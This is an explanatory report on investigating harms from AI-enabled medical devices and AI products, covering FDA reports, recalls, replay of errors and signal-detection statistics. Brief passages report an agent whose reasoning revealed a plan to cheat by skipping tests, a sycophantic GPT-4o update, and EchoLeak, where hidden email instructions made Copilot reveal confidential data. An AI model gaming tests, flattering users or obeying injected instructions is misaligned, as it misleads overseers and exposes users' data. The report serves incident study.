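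The reported "device problems" were rarely errors by the AI. In 203 of the 266 reports, the device had failed to capture any data, usually because of a mechanical or similar fault. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Only 25 reports, or 9%, mainly concerned errors by an algorithm. More than half of the reports of harm involved extra exposure to X-rays, typically because staff had to repeat a scan.

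Whether an event counts as a device problem or a use problem also depends on who classifies it, and manufacturers filed 241 of the reports. Five reports involved people who had heart attacks around the time that a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The manufacturer attributed these events to users because the monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms, and a person can have a heart attack with a normal one. At least one of the five people delayed seeking care because of the result. Even if the algorithm was correct every time, showing "normal" to someone with chest pain can contribute to harm.

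Medtronic gave a similar explanation for its AI-assisted heart monitors. According to Tuoi Tre News, at least 16 reports alleged that the monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event and that the way data was displayed, not the AI, had caused some of the other incidents. A problem with the display is still a fault in the device, and Medtronic declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

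Later work has not settled how often AI is to blame. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. This is close to the 9% in the earlier analysis, but a report that doesn't mention software may lack detail.

Researchers can't easily pick out the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that the level of detail varied between reports and between countries. The standard naming system for medical devices has no codes specific to AI, so the researchers had to screen reports partly by hand. They tried language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

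Investigators also have little to compare a suspected AI error with. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found 489 adverse events reported for 36 of them. Manufacturers had listed algorithmic errors as a potential risk for only 29 of the devices.

Recalls may be no more informative, even though the manufacturer has to give a reason, because studies differ on the most common cause. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) analysed 162 recalls of AI devices and found that software design was the most common cause, at 42%, while use error accounted for only two recalls. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that "use-related deviations" most often triggered recalls of AI devices.

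These findings may be compatible. If a confusing screen leads doctors to misread a result, one classification could treat the misreading as the trigger while another treats the screen's design as the cause. The causes listed in the first study also come mainly from manufacturers, although the FDA checks their reasoning. For 23% of the AI recalls, the listed cause was "under investigation by firm", compared with 9% of recalls of other devices. This may be because AI faults are harder to explain or because the AI recalls are more recent.

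### What makes AI harder

A person who approves an AI's output may be responsible for checking it, but the output can still be a cause of the harm. Suppose a doctor signs an AI-drafted note with the wrong dose, and the developer blames the doctor for not catching it. If the patient would have taken the right dose had the draft been correct, both the draft and the signature contributed to the harm. An investigator should also ask how many competent doctors would have missed the error, as most did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, because a failure that most users would miss is a predictable result of the product's design.

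Random variation makes it hard to confirm that an error happened. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Suppose the note-drafting tool writes 50 instead of 15 in 5% of its attempts at a particular recording. A developer who reruns the recording once has a 95% chance of missing the error. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing the error at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the developer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of reproducing it. At an error rate of 1 in 2,000, the developer would need about 6,000 runs. The rate for a recording that has already failed once is probably higher than the tool's average, because unclear speech makes errors more likely.

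Developers also change their products often, sometimes without telling users. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices examined had undergone software updates. An update can change the product's behaviour in ways that even the developer struggles to explain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had full access to its own records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

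An AI system's behavior can change even when the model does not. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer includes with every conversation. A record of only the model's version would not have included the cause.

Finally, several companies may have contributed to one product. A hospital might buy the note-drafting tool from one company, which rents the language model from a second and the speech recognition from a third, and runs everything on a fourth company's servers. The hospital knows what happened to the patient, and the model's developer knows when the model changed. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, no single organisation can see all the signs of harm.

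It can even be unclear who made the product. When Reuters asked Johnson & Johnson about the TruDi reports, the company referred Reuters to Integra. Acclarent says in court that it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI failures, lists Acclarent as the alleged developer and the surgeon as the deployer. The entry marks the whole account as alleged and relies only on the Reuters investigation.

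### What makes AI easier

AI also has an advantage over hardware, because a developer that has kept the right records can repeat what happened. The maker of a hip implant can examine one that a surgeon has removed, but it can't repeat the five years the implant spent in the patient. A software developer can rerun the same input many times and change one component at a time.

Suppose the developer of the note-drafting tool still has the recording in which the doctor said 15. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, so the developer suspects the speech recognition. It runs three tests, with these invented results:

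| What the developer runs | Drafts with 50 milligrams | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The recording, on the version in use that day | 12 of 200 | The tool makes this error in about 6% of attempts |
| A corrected transcript, on the same version | 0 of 200 | The error arises in speech recognition |
| The recording, on the previous version | 11 of 200 | The latest update isn't to blame |

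If the true error rate were still 6%, the chance of 200 correct drafts in a row would be about 4 in a million, so the zero is convincing. Rerunning each only once could have misled the developer about all three.

Replay fails if the records no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. These limits protect patients' privacy, but a hospital may take more than a month to trace an illness back to a dose.

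Replay can also fail because the developer has retired the model, or because something outside the model has changed. If the tool looked up the patient's prescriptions before writing the note, an exact replay requires the prescription list as it was that day.

Even a perfect replay shows only what the software did, not whether the doctor read the dose or whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway.

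### A framework for AI agents

Deciding whether an AI system caused harm is more complicated when the system acts as well as writes. An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a prescribing system. Ezell and colleagues propose a method for investigating incidents involving agents, based on how safety investigators in fields such as aviation trace accidents through a chain of causes. They divide the causes into three types.

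| Type of cause | What it includes | Possible example if the tool could also send prescriptions | Records that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The connecting code drops the decimal point from "1.5" | System prompt, logs from the connecting code, technical documents, change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the available tools and the information they provide | The patient's medication list is out of date | User's prompts, information from outside sources, tool versions and errors |
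| Cognitive | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent has the right list but overlooks the patient's kidney disease | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe how an agent behaves, without assuming that agents think as people do. Causes can also combine. For example, an agent may overlook kidney disease (a cognitive cause) because its training data included few patients with the disease (a system cause). Because the types can overlap, the aim is to find a useful correction rather than the one right label.

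Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this can help with all three types. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But written reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer, so it is better treated as a lead to investigate than as proof.

Under the proposal, every incident report should identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools the agent could use, and include settings such as the temperature and the random seed (a number that lets a developer repeat the same random choices). Developers should also keep the full logs, with times and anonymised user identifiers, and a record of the changes in each version, in case an investigator asks for them. For severe incidents, investigators may need access to the model itself.

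EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows how little investigators can conclude without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's defences hadn't caught the malicious input or blocked the harmful output. But they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures might need different fixes.

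Outsiders who analyze AI incidents also seldom know the exact causes, so experts have to infer the likely technical ones, as Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Their system marks each cause as "known" or "potential". Similar labels would have helped readers of the device reports on the glucose meter deaths.

Official forms differ in how much they ask about causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template first asks what went wrong and what probably caused it, and asks for the definitive cause only in the final report. The OECD's framework asks from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. The European approach seems safer for a first report, because someone who must choose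 a category within days may guess, and people using the database couldn't tell that guess from a finding.

### Recording which version was in use

These investigations depend on knowing which product was involved. A 2013 FDA rule requires most medical devices to carry a unique device identifier. One part of this code identifies the manufacturer and the version or model, and another can give details such as the batch or serial number. If a batch of implants is faulty, a hospital that has stored the codes can find every patient who received one. Chen, Teng and colleagues cite a proposal to use the codes to speed up recalls, which often start late.

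However, hospitals have been slow to put these codes into patients' health records. A code that is only on the packaging can help someone fill in a report about a device they still have, but it can't link an injury to an implant that a surgeon put in years earlier.

The equivalent for AI is to attach to each output a record of the version and configuration that produced it. For the note-drafting tool, this would include the system prompt, the temperature, the tools available, and the versions of the product, the language model and the speech recognition. Software could add this automatically, so doctors wouldn't have to copy a code from a label. But hospitals would have to store the record with the note, or it could disappear when the developer deleted its logs.

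The date of an error is a poor substitute for a record of the model version. Suppose the developer releases an update to its 400 hospitals in stages between 1 and 10 March, and a doctor reports a wrong dose in a note from 5 March. Without that record, nobody at the hospital can tell whether the old model or the new one wrote the note.

The European Commission's draft template asks for a product's software and firmware versions, along with its serial or batch number. These may not be enough to identify the model involved if the product relies on another company's model. If the supplier changes the model but keeps its name, outputs from two different models will have the same label. The product's developer could prevent this by paying for a fixed version of the model or requiring the supplier to give every change a new version number.

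## Finding a pattern in reports

A record of the model version helps an investigator explain a single wrong dose, but showing that a product gets doses wrong unusually often requires many reports and a baseline to compare them with. The natural baseline is how much people use the product. Regulators seldom have that figure, so analysts have had to find other baselines.

### A count is not a rate

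Surgeons implant MAGEC rods to support the spines of young children with scoliosis. As a child grows, staff lengthen the rods with a remote controller, which spares the child repeated operations. In *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, Filan, Bowey and Joyce (2024) found 1,016 usable reports about the rods in MAUDE, 99% of them from the manufacturer.

To turn this count into a rate, Filan and colleagues needed the number of children with the rods, which the manufacturer doesn't provide. A London research centre had put it at 3,000 worldwide in 2019. They guessed that another 3,000 children had received rods by late 2023, for a total of 6,000 and a rate of about one report for every six children. The rate would be one in four if 1,000 more children had received them, and one in ten if 7,000 had. The count was also uncertain, because most children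 have two rods and, without unique identifiers, the researchers couldn't tell whether two reports concerned the same child.

The share of reports that mention a fault can be much higher than the share of devices that have it. Of 302 reports on rods made before 26 March 2015, 109 (36%) described a broken drive pin, a part of the lengthening mechanism. Filan and colleagues give 56.5%, apparently because they divided by the 193 reports without a broken pin. The manufacturer had put the risk of a broken pin at 5%. Both 36% and 5% could be right, because rods that work normally rarely prompt a report.

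### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality analysis is a way to look for signals without knowing how much people use a product. It compares the mix of problems in reports on one product with the mix in reports on other products. The method comes from drug safety, and Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the usual versions. All of them start from a two-by-two table:

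| | Reports of the problem of interest | Reports of other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The two simplest measures are the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR):

**PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]**

**ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)**

A ratio of 1 means the problem makes up the same share of reports on this product as of reports on the others. Analysts usually flag a product-problem pair if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. Another common rule for the PRR requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in 20.

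Suppose a database holds 200 reports on the note-drafting tool, 40 of which concern wrong doses. It also holds 30,000 reports on other products, 300 of which concern wrong doses.

| | Wrong dose | Other problems | Total | Share that concern wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-drafting tool | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| All other products | 300 | 29,700 | 30,000 | 1% |

The PRR is 20% ÷ 1% = 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 27. The ROR is (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (300 ÷ 29,700), or about 25. Chi-square is over 600, so the tool easily exceeds every threshold.

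This means that wrong doses make up 20 times as large a share of the tool's reports, not that the tool is 20 times as likely to get a dose wrong. Cutroneo and colleagues call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and treat it as a first screening step. Someone then has to check whether the problem is already known and read the reports to see whether they suggest a cause. Many published drug studies skip these checks and present the ratio as a risk, which critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

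The method can work even when many problems go unreported. If people report only one in ten of the tool's problems, whatever the type, a and b shrink by the same proportion and neither ratio changes. The ROR also stays the same if wrong doses are harder to notice than crashes, as long as the difference is the same for every product.

AI may not meet that condition, because its errors can be unusually hard to notice. If people reported the tool's wrong doses a tenth as often as those of other products, there would be 4 reports instead of 40. The PRR would fall to about 2.4, and with so few reports the tool would no longer meet either rule.

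### Products that share a model

Now suppose that all the other products run on the same AI model as the note-drafting tool and make the same mistake. Of their 30,000 reports, 6,000 concern wrong doses. The tool's own reports haven't changed, but the PRR falls to 20% ÷ 20% = 1, and the ROR also falls to 1. The signal disappears because the tool is being compared with products that have the same problem.

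This matters even if only some of the products share the model. If half of the 30,000 reports came from products on the same model, 3,150 of them would concern wrong doses and the PRR would be 1.9, just under the threshold of 2.

In drug safety, this effect is called masking, and it can be severe. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* looked at reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. It checked 34 drugs that should have had an ROR of about 1 because no link with the condition was expected. Their median ROR was 0.16, because a few groups of drugs accounted for most of the osteonecrosis reports and raised the background rate that other drugs were compared with. At that level, a drug would need a sixfold excess of reports to reach an ROR of 1. Removing the reports on the dominant drugs raised the median to 0.44.

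*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites evidence that important masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But these databases cover many different substances, whereas many AI products may depend on a few models from a few companies.

An analyst could avoid the problem by comparing the tool with products that use a different model, or with notes that doctors typed themselves. The first comparison works only if reports name the underlying model.

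### Small counts

Ratios are unstable when there are few reports. If 0.01 reports of some combination are expected by chance and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100, but a single report is very little evidence. Bayesian methods deal with this by pulling ratios from small counts towards 1.

These methods compare a with the number of reports that would arrive if product and problem were unrelated:

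**expected count = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d)**

In the original example, the expected count is 200 × 340 ÷ 30,200, or about 2.25 reports, and the observed count is 40. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. Here it is about 4.2. An IC of 0 means the counts match, and each additional unit doubles the ratio. Analysts usually flag a combination if the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above 0.

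A simple way to shrink ratios based on small counts is to add half a report to both the observed and expected counts before dividing. One report against 0.01 expected then gives a ratio of 2.9 instead of 100, while 100 reports against 1 expected still gives 67. The note-drafting tool's ratio falls from 17.8 to 14.7.

The Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker (MGPS) uses the whole database to calculate how far to shrink each ratio. It estimates how ratios vary across all combinations of product and problem, then treats each new ratio as a draw from that distribution. Analysts usually flag a combination when the lower end of the ratio's 90% interval, known as EB05, is at least 2.

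### What distorts the ratio

Shrinkage protects against chance but not against bias in the reports. The table shows how several kinds of bias and change would affect the original PRR of 20 if reports on other products stayed the same.

| What happens | Wrong doses among the tool's reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 200 | 20 |
| 30 of the 40 wrong-dose reports turn out to be duplicates | 10 of 170 | 5.9 |
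| A news story prompts 100 more reports of wrong doses | 140 of 300 | 47 |
| Staff file half of the tool's wrong doses under another code | 20 of 200 | 10 |
| The tool starts to crash, which prompts 1,800 more reports | 40 of 2,000 | 2 |
| Every kind of problem with the tool becomes twice as common | 80 of 400 | 20 |

The last two rows are the most worrying, because the tool gets worse while the PRR falls or stays the same. Disproportionality analysis can find a product that fails in an unusual way, but not one that simply fails more often. To detect the latter, an analyst needs usage figures, or at least a reason to think usage and reporting have been steady.

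The spinal rod reports contain several of these distortions. In April 2020, 132 reports arrived, or 13% of the total for about ten years. Safety notices had come out that February and April, so this could be stimulated reporting. Filan and colleagues couldn't tell, because most reports didn't give the date of the event. Coding was also poor, with 125 reports using vague terms such as "broken", which could mean that a rod had snapped or would no longer lengthen.

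### How the methods have performed on devices

Researchers have published few tests of these methods on device reports. *Medical device active surveillance of spontaneous reports* (2020) reviewed 105 articles on finding signals and found that 84% used registries. Only 14% aimed to detect problems with devices, while 83% were about the results of surgery. *Challenges associated with the safety signal detection process* found that coding varied widely and that there was no agreed method or gold standard.

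The most detailed test concerns pelvic mesh, an implant that caused severe chronic pain in some women. In November 2017, Australia's regulator withdrew the mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, one of its main uses. In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026) examined the Australian reports from 2012 to 2017 to see how early a signal would have appeared. They used software to identify reports about pain, then applied three methods to the data at quarterly intervals.

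By the end of 2014, 26 of 45 reports on pelvic mesh concerned pain, compared with 15 of 58 on hernia and other mesh, a PRR of 2.2. All three methods could have detected the signal as early as the third quarter of 2014, about three years before the withdrawal. It isn't clear that an alarm would have led to an earlier withdrawal, because the regulator had known of complications for years and reviewed the mesh in 2008.

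To measure false alarms, Kelly and colleagues pooled all the mesh reports and randomly relabelled them as "mesh A" or "mesh B" 1,000 times, so any signal had to be false. They also simulated errors in how the software sorted the real reports.

| Method | False alarms | Simulations in which the real signal came later than the fourth quarter of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.9% | Less than 2% |
| Information component | 3.3% | Less than 2% |
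| Maximised sequential probability ratio test | Less than 0.5% | 16.6% |

The third method is designed for repeated testing. The researchers had to adjust the other two because checking the data every quarter creates many chances for a false signal. A regulator that monitored 1,000 harmless combinations for a similar period could expect about 49 false alarms with the PRR, even after the adjustment, but fewer than five with the third method.

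Kelly and colleagues also found that the timing of the signal was stable when they compared pelvic mesh with hernia mesh, but varied widely when they compared it with all other devices. They concluded that analysts should compare similar devices. For AI, this advice conflicts with the need to avoid masking, because similar products are especially likely to share a model.

In a second test, *Disproportionality analysis for signal detection of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator-related adverse events* (2012) applied MGPS to the FDA's 2006 reports on 11 brands of lead, the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some Sprint Fidelis leads had fractured or caused needless shocks, and the brand had the highest EB05 for both problems. The FDA became aware of the problem in January 2007, and the manufacturer withdrew the leads that October, so MGPS could have detected it earlier.

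Both tests benefited from hindsight, because the researchers already knew which device was faulty and roughly what to look for. A regulator has to search thousands of combinations without knowing which matter. Evidence from drugs suggests that performance also depends heavily on the database. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison across several drug databases in which no method was consistently best. As a drug aged, a smaller share of the signals turned out to be real, partly because publicity and a growing number of background reports made real problems harder to pick out.

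### Groups that appear too often in reports

An analyst can compare the people in the reports with the people who use the product, instead of comparing products. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) develops a test for this, aimed at systems that harm some groups more than others. Suppose patients over 80 make up 10% of the people whose notes the tool drafts but 25% of the people in reports of wrong doses. Their share of those reports is then 2.5 times their share of all patients whose notes the tool drafts.

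That could be because the tool makes more mistakes with their notes or because they report more of the mistakes. The test handles this with an assumption. Let β be the factor by which the group is overrepresented in the reports, and let *b* be the most by which its reports per harmful event could exceed the average. Then:

**group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b**

For example, if a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and no group is more than 25% more likely than average to report a harm, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The analyst needs to know each group's share of users, but not the total number of users or the share of harms they report.

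*b* is hard to choose because it can't be determined from the reports. If relatives of patients over 80 check prescriptions carefully, *b* could be 2.5, and the excess in the example would prove nothing. The test can also miss a group that suffers more harm but seldom reports it.

Reports arrive one at a time, and Dai and colleagues wanted a test that an analyst could run after each one without accumulating false alarms. One of their methods works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the group's share of reports exceeds a limit. If the group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the limit is 20%. With the largest bet the method allows, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8.

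If the group's true share is exactly 20%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. An analyst who monitors 29 groups and flags one only when its stake reaches 290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the group's true share is 50%, its stake typically reaches 290 after about 31 reports.

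Dai and colleagues tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. This was again a test in hindsight, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to combine separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

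Doctors can diagnose myocarditis, but many wrong doses go unnoticed, so the same test would take longer for the note-drafting tool. It would also miss an update that doubled errors for everyone, because each group's share of the reports would stay the same. A developer could solve this second problem by releasing the update to half the hospitals and treating each version as a group. The new version would write half of the notes but account for two-thirds of the wrong-dose reports. Under the earlier assumptions about how many errors people notice and report, there would be about 34 reports a year. Even a simple one-off test would need close to 60 reports for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 21 months.

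### Reading AI incident databases

Most AI products have no equivalent of MAUDE. The main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely on news stories. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that news coverage favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English and neglects harm that is chronic or spread thinly. News outlets may report a suicide linked to a chatbot, but they almost certainly won't report a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches.

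A rise in the number of incidents in these databases could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. Two proposals from 2026 try to separate these explanations.

Mengesha and colleagues first define exactly which harm to count, among whom and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the trends.

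| Category | Harm per use | Use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Flat or falling | Rising | Keep monitoring |
| Concentrating | Flat or rising | Falling | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Flat or falling | Continue the current approach |

Comparing trends cancels out any constant bias. If news stories cover 1% of cases in both years, the trend is still right. The method also lets analysts decline to give an answer, for example when experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

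But the categories don't always work well. After the hypothetical update, the note-drafting tool makes twice as many errors in the same number of notes, which is an escalating trend in the table. In a fuller version of the method, which allows for uncertainty, a trend is unclassifiable if either harm per use or exposure is flat, so an analyst who knew the number of notes was steady would have to call the doubling of errors unclassifiable.

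Abraham and colleagues borrow from the way health agencies track epidemics. They place each type of incident in one of six phases: no evidence of occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. Each phase has its own suggested response, such as early-warning monitoring or compulsory reporting. To choose a phase, they correct the incident count for reporting delays, divide it by a measure of exposure, and adjust for media attention, which they measure partly with Google searches.

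Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report crashes and miles driven, which let them compare incidents reported in the news with official records. The news data contained only 75 incidents in 128 months, with none in 57% of months, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. They concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate and proposed that expert panels choose the phase, using the models as one source of evidence.

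This is a sensible conclusion, but they haven't shown that panels would do better. The phases they assigned were preliminary, and experts might disagree about where one phase ends and another begins. Exposure is also much harder to measure outside driving. For deepfakes, they used the number of stars that popular deepfake software had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, which may have little to do with how many people use it for fraud.

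People may give such judgements more weight than the evidence supports. In early 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database said deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### Sorting reports with language models

All these methods require someone to decide what each report is about. Reporters often choose the wrong code, the important details may appear only in the narrative, and reading every narrative is slow.

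Language models can do much of this reading. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to classify 1,841 FDA reports on AI devices. Its labels for the type of event (death, injury or malfunction) matched human classifications in 93% of a sample of reports, compared with 72% for simple keyword rules.

The model also chose codes for the device problem from a list of 487. Reviewers judged a sample of the codes where the model and the manufacturer differed, without knowing which were the model's. When they had a preference, they chose the model's event type 88% of the time and its problem code 74% of the time. These figures are approximate because the reviewers didn't always agree with one another.

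Recoding can change which problems seem most common. The second most frequent problem was poor image quality in the manufacturers' codes but a defective component in the model's codes. The difference came mainly from reports on one ultrasound system, in which a faulty probe had degraded the images. An analyst who relied on the manufacturers' codes might have looked for a software fault.

In six reports, the model and the manufacturer disagreed about whether to classify the event as a death. In one, a stroke patient vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and staff could not see her distress because of the camera's position. The manufacturer had coded this as an injury, but the model coded it as a death, and all four reviewers agreed with the model. In the other five, the model removed the "death" label, and the reviewers unanimously supported the change in three.

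Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can recover details the reporter left out, and some of the narratives were only a few words long.

Even a small error rate in labeling reports can hide a signal when the problem is rare among the comparison products. Suppose a model finds every wrong-dose report in the original example but also mislabels 5% of the other reports as wrong doses. The tool's count of wrong-dose reports rises from 40 to 48 out of 200, while the count for other products rises from 300 to 1,785 out of 30,000, so the PRR falls from 20 to 4.

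Analysts can correct for such errors if people check a random sample of the model's labels. If the sample shows that the model mislabels 5% of unrelated reports for both the tool and the other products, analysts can calculate the true shares of 20% and 1%. The sample has to be large enough to measure the error rate precisely, because an estimate of 4% would give a corrected PRR of about 10 rather than 20.

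## Measuring performance in use

Accurate labels make reports more useful, but they don't reveal errors that nobody reported. Active surveillance can find such errors because it records what happened to every patient or checks a random sample of outputs. Analysts then know how often a product failed out of the times it could have failed, and they can find problems that no single user would have noticed.

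### Hip implants

Joint registries are the best-known example. A registry records each joint replacement, including the patient, the implant and the date. It also records any revision, which is a further operation to remove or replace the implant. Analysts can then compare the share of each brand's implants that surgeons revised within a given number of years.

Australia's national registry, which began in 1999, helped expose problems with the ASR, a hip implant from DePuy in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. Such implants can shed metal particles that damage the surrounding tissue. In 2007, the registry reported an unusually high revision rate for the ASR. It later reported a five-year revision rate of 9.3% for ASR total hip replacements, compared with 3.4% for other conventional ones.

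The problem extended beyond one brand. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012) analysed 402,051 operations from the registry for England and Wales. Among younger women, the five-year revision rate was 6.1% for one common size of metal-on-metal implant and 1.6% for a standard implant with a plastic socket.

Hip implants fail for many reasons, so a surgeon who revises one after four years has little reason to suspect the brand. The pattern showed up in the registry's data because they included the total number of implants as well as the failures. But a registry can't withdraw a product, and DePuy didn't take the ASR off the Australian market until December 2009, more than two years after the first warning. It recalled the device worldwide in August 2010.

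### The Mynx closure device

Cardiologists often reach the heart through an artery in the groin, and the Mynx is a device that seals the hole afterwards. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) monitored the device's safety using an American registry of procedures to open narrowed heart arteries. They compared 73,124 patients who received a Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 with similar patients who received other closure devices. They identified similar patients by propensity score, the estimated chance that a patient would receive a Mynx given their recorded characteristics.

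| Outcome | Mynx | Other closure devices | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42 to 1.78) |
| Bleeding at the access site | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10 to 1.62) |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13 to 1.34) |

The first alerts came within 12 months of monitoring. Resnic and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 48,992 patients from 2014 and 2015 and confirmed all of those alerts.

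The case of the Mynx, a vascular closure device, is the closest medical device precedent for AI errors spread thinly across many uses. The Mynx was associated with about one extra vascular complication for every 250 patients. Bleeding is a known risk with any closure device, so a cardiologist who saw a patient bleed could not tell whether that was one of the extra complications.

Matching accounts only for characteristics the registry recorded, so an unrecorded difference between the groups could explain some of the excess. The results also appeared more than three years after the main monitoring period ended. Most importantly, the method relied on a registry that already recorded which device each patient received and whether complications followed. Few hospitals keep an equivalent record of which AI output a doctor relied on and whether it was right.

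### The FDA's own system

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to extend its active surveillance of drugs to medical devices. In 2024 the GAO reported that the agency had only begun to build a system for devices, which it planned to start using with a small number of products by the end of that year. One obstacle is that many health records and insurance claims still lack the unique device identifier.

The FDA is at an even earlier stage with AI. In autumn 2025 it was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and a year later its contractor was looking for hospitals to help develop a method.

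### Auditing a sample of notes

Auditors can check the note-drafting tool without a patient registry by comparing each draft with the recording of the visit to see whether the dose matches. Suppose they check 18,000 notes, chosen at random from all 400 hospitals. They should find about 9 wrong doses at the old rate of 1 in 2,000, and 18 at the new rate of 1 in 1,000.

The actual number of errors will vary by chance, so the auditors need to decide in advance how many should raise an alarm. If they choose 15, the audit has about a 4% chance of a false alarm when the error rate hasn't changed, and a 79% chance of detecting that it has doubled.

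Pooling makes the audit practical because each hospital would contribute only 45 notes. A hospital working alone would have to audit all 18,000, which is almost nine months of its notes. If each check took five minutes, the pooled audit would take 1,500 hours in total, or just under four hours per hospital.

So far this assumes that auditors catch every error and never flag a correct dose, but neither is likely. Radiologists looking for planted errors missed between a tenth and a half of them, depending on the study and how experienced the radiologists were. The table shows what happens when auditors make mistakes.

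| Auditors' performance | Errors expected at the old and new rates | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 9 and 18 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
| Catch 60%, with the same alarm | 5.4 and 10.8 | 15 | Less than 0.1% | 13% |
| Catch 60%, with a lower alarm | 5.4 and 10.8 | 10 | 5% | 64% |
| Catch 60%, but check 30,000 notes | 9 and 18 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
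| Catch every error, but also flag 1 correct note in 2,000 | 18 and 27 | 26 | 4% | 60% |

An auditor's missed errors are therefore manageable if someone has measured the miss rate. Otherwise, the alarm threshold may be set far too high, as in the second row.

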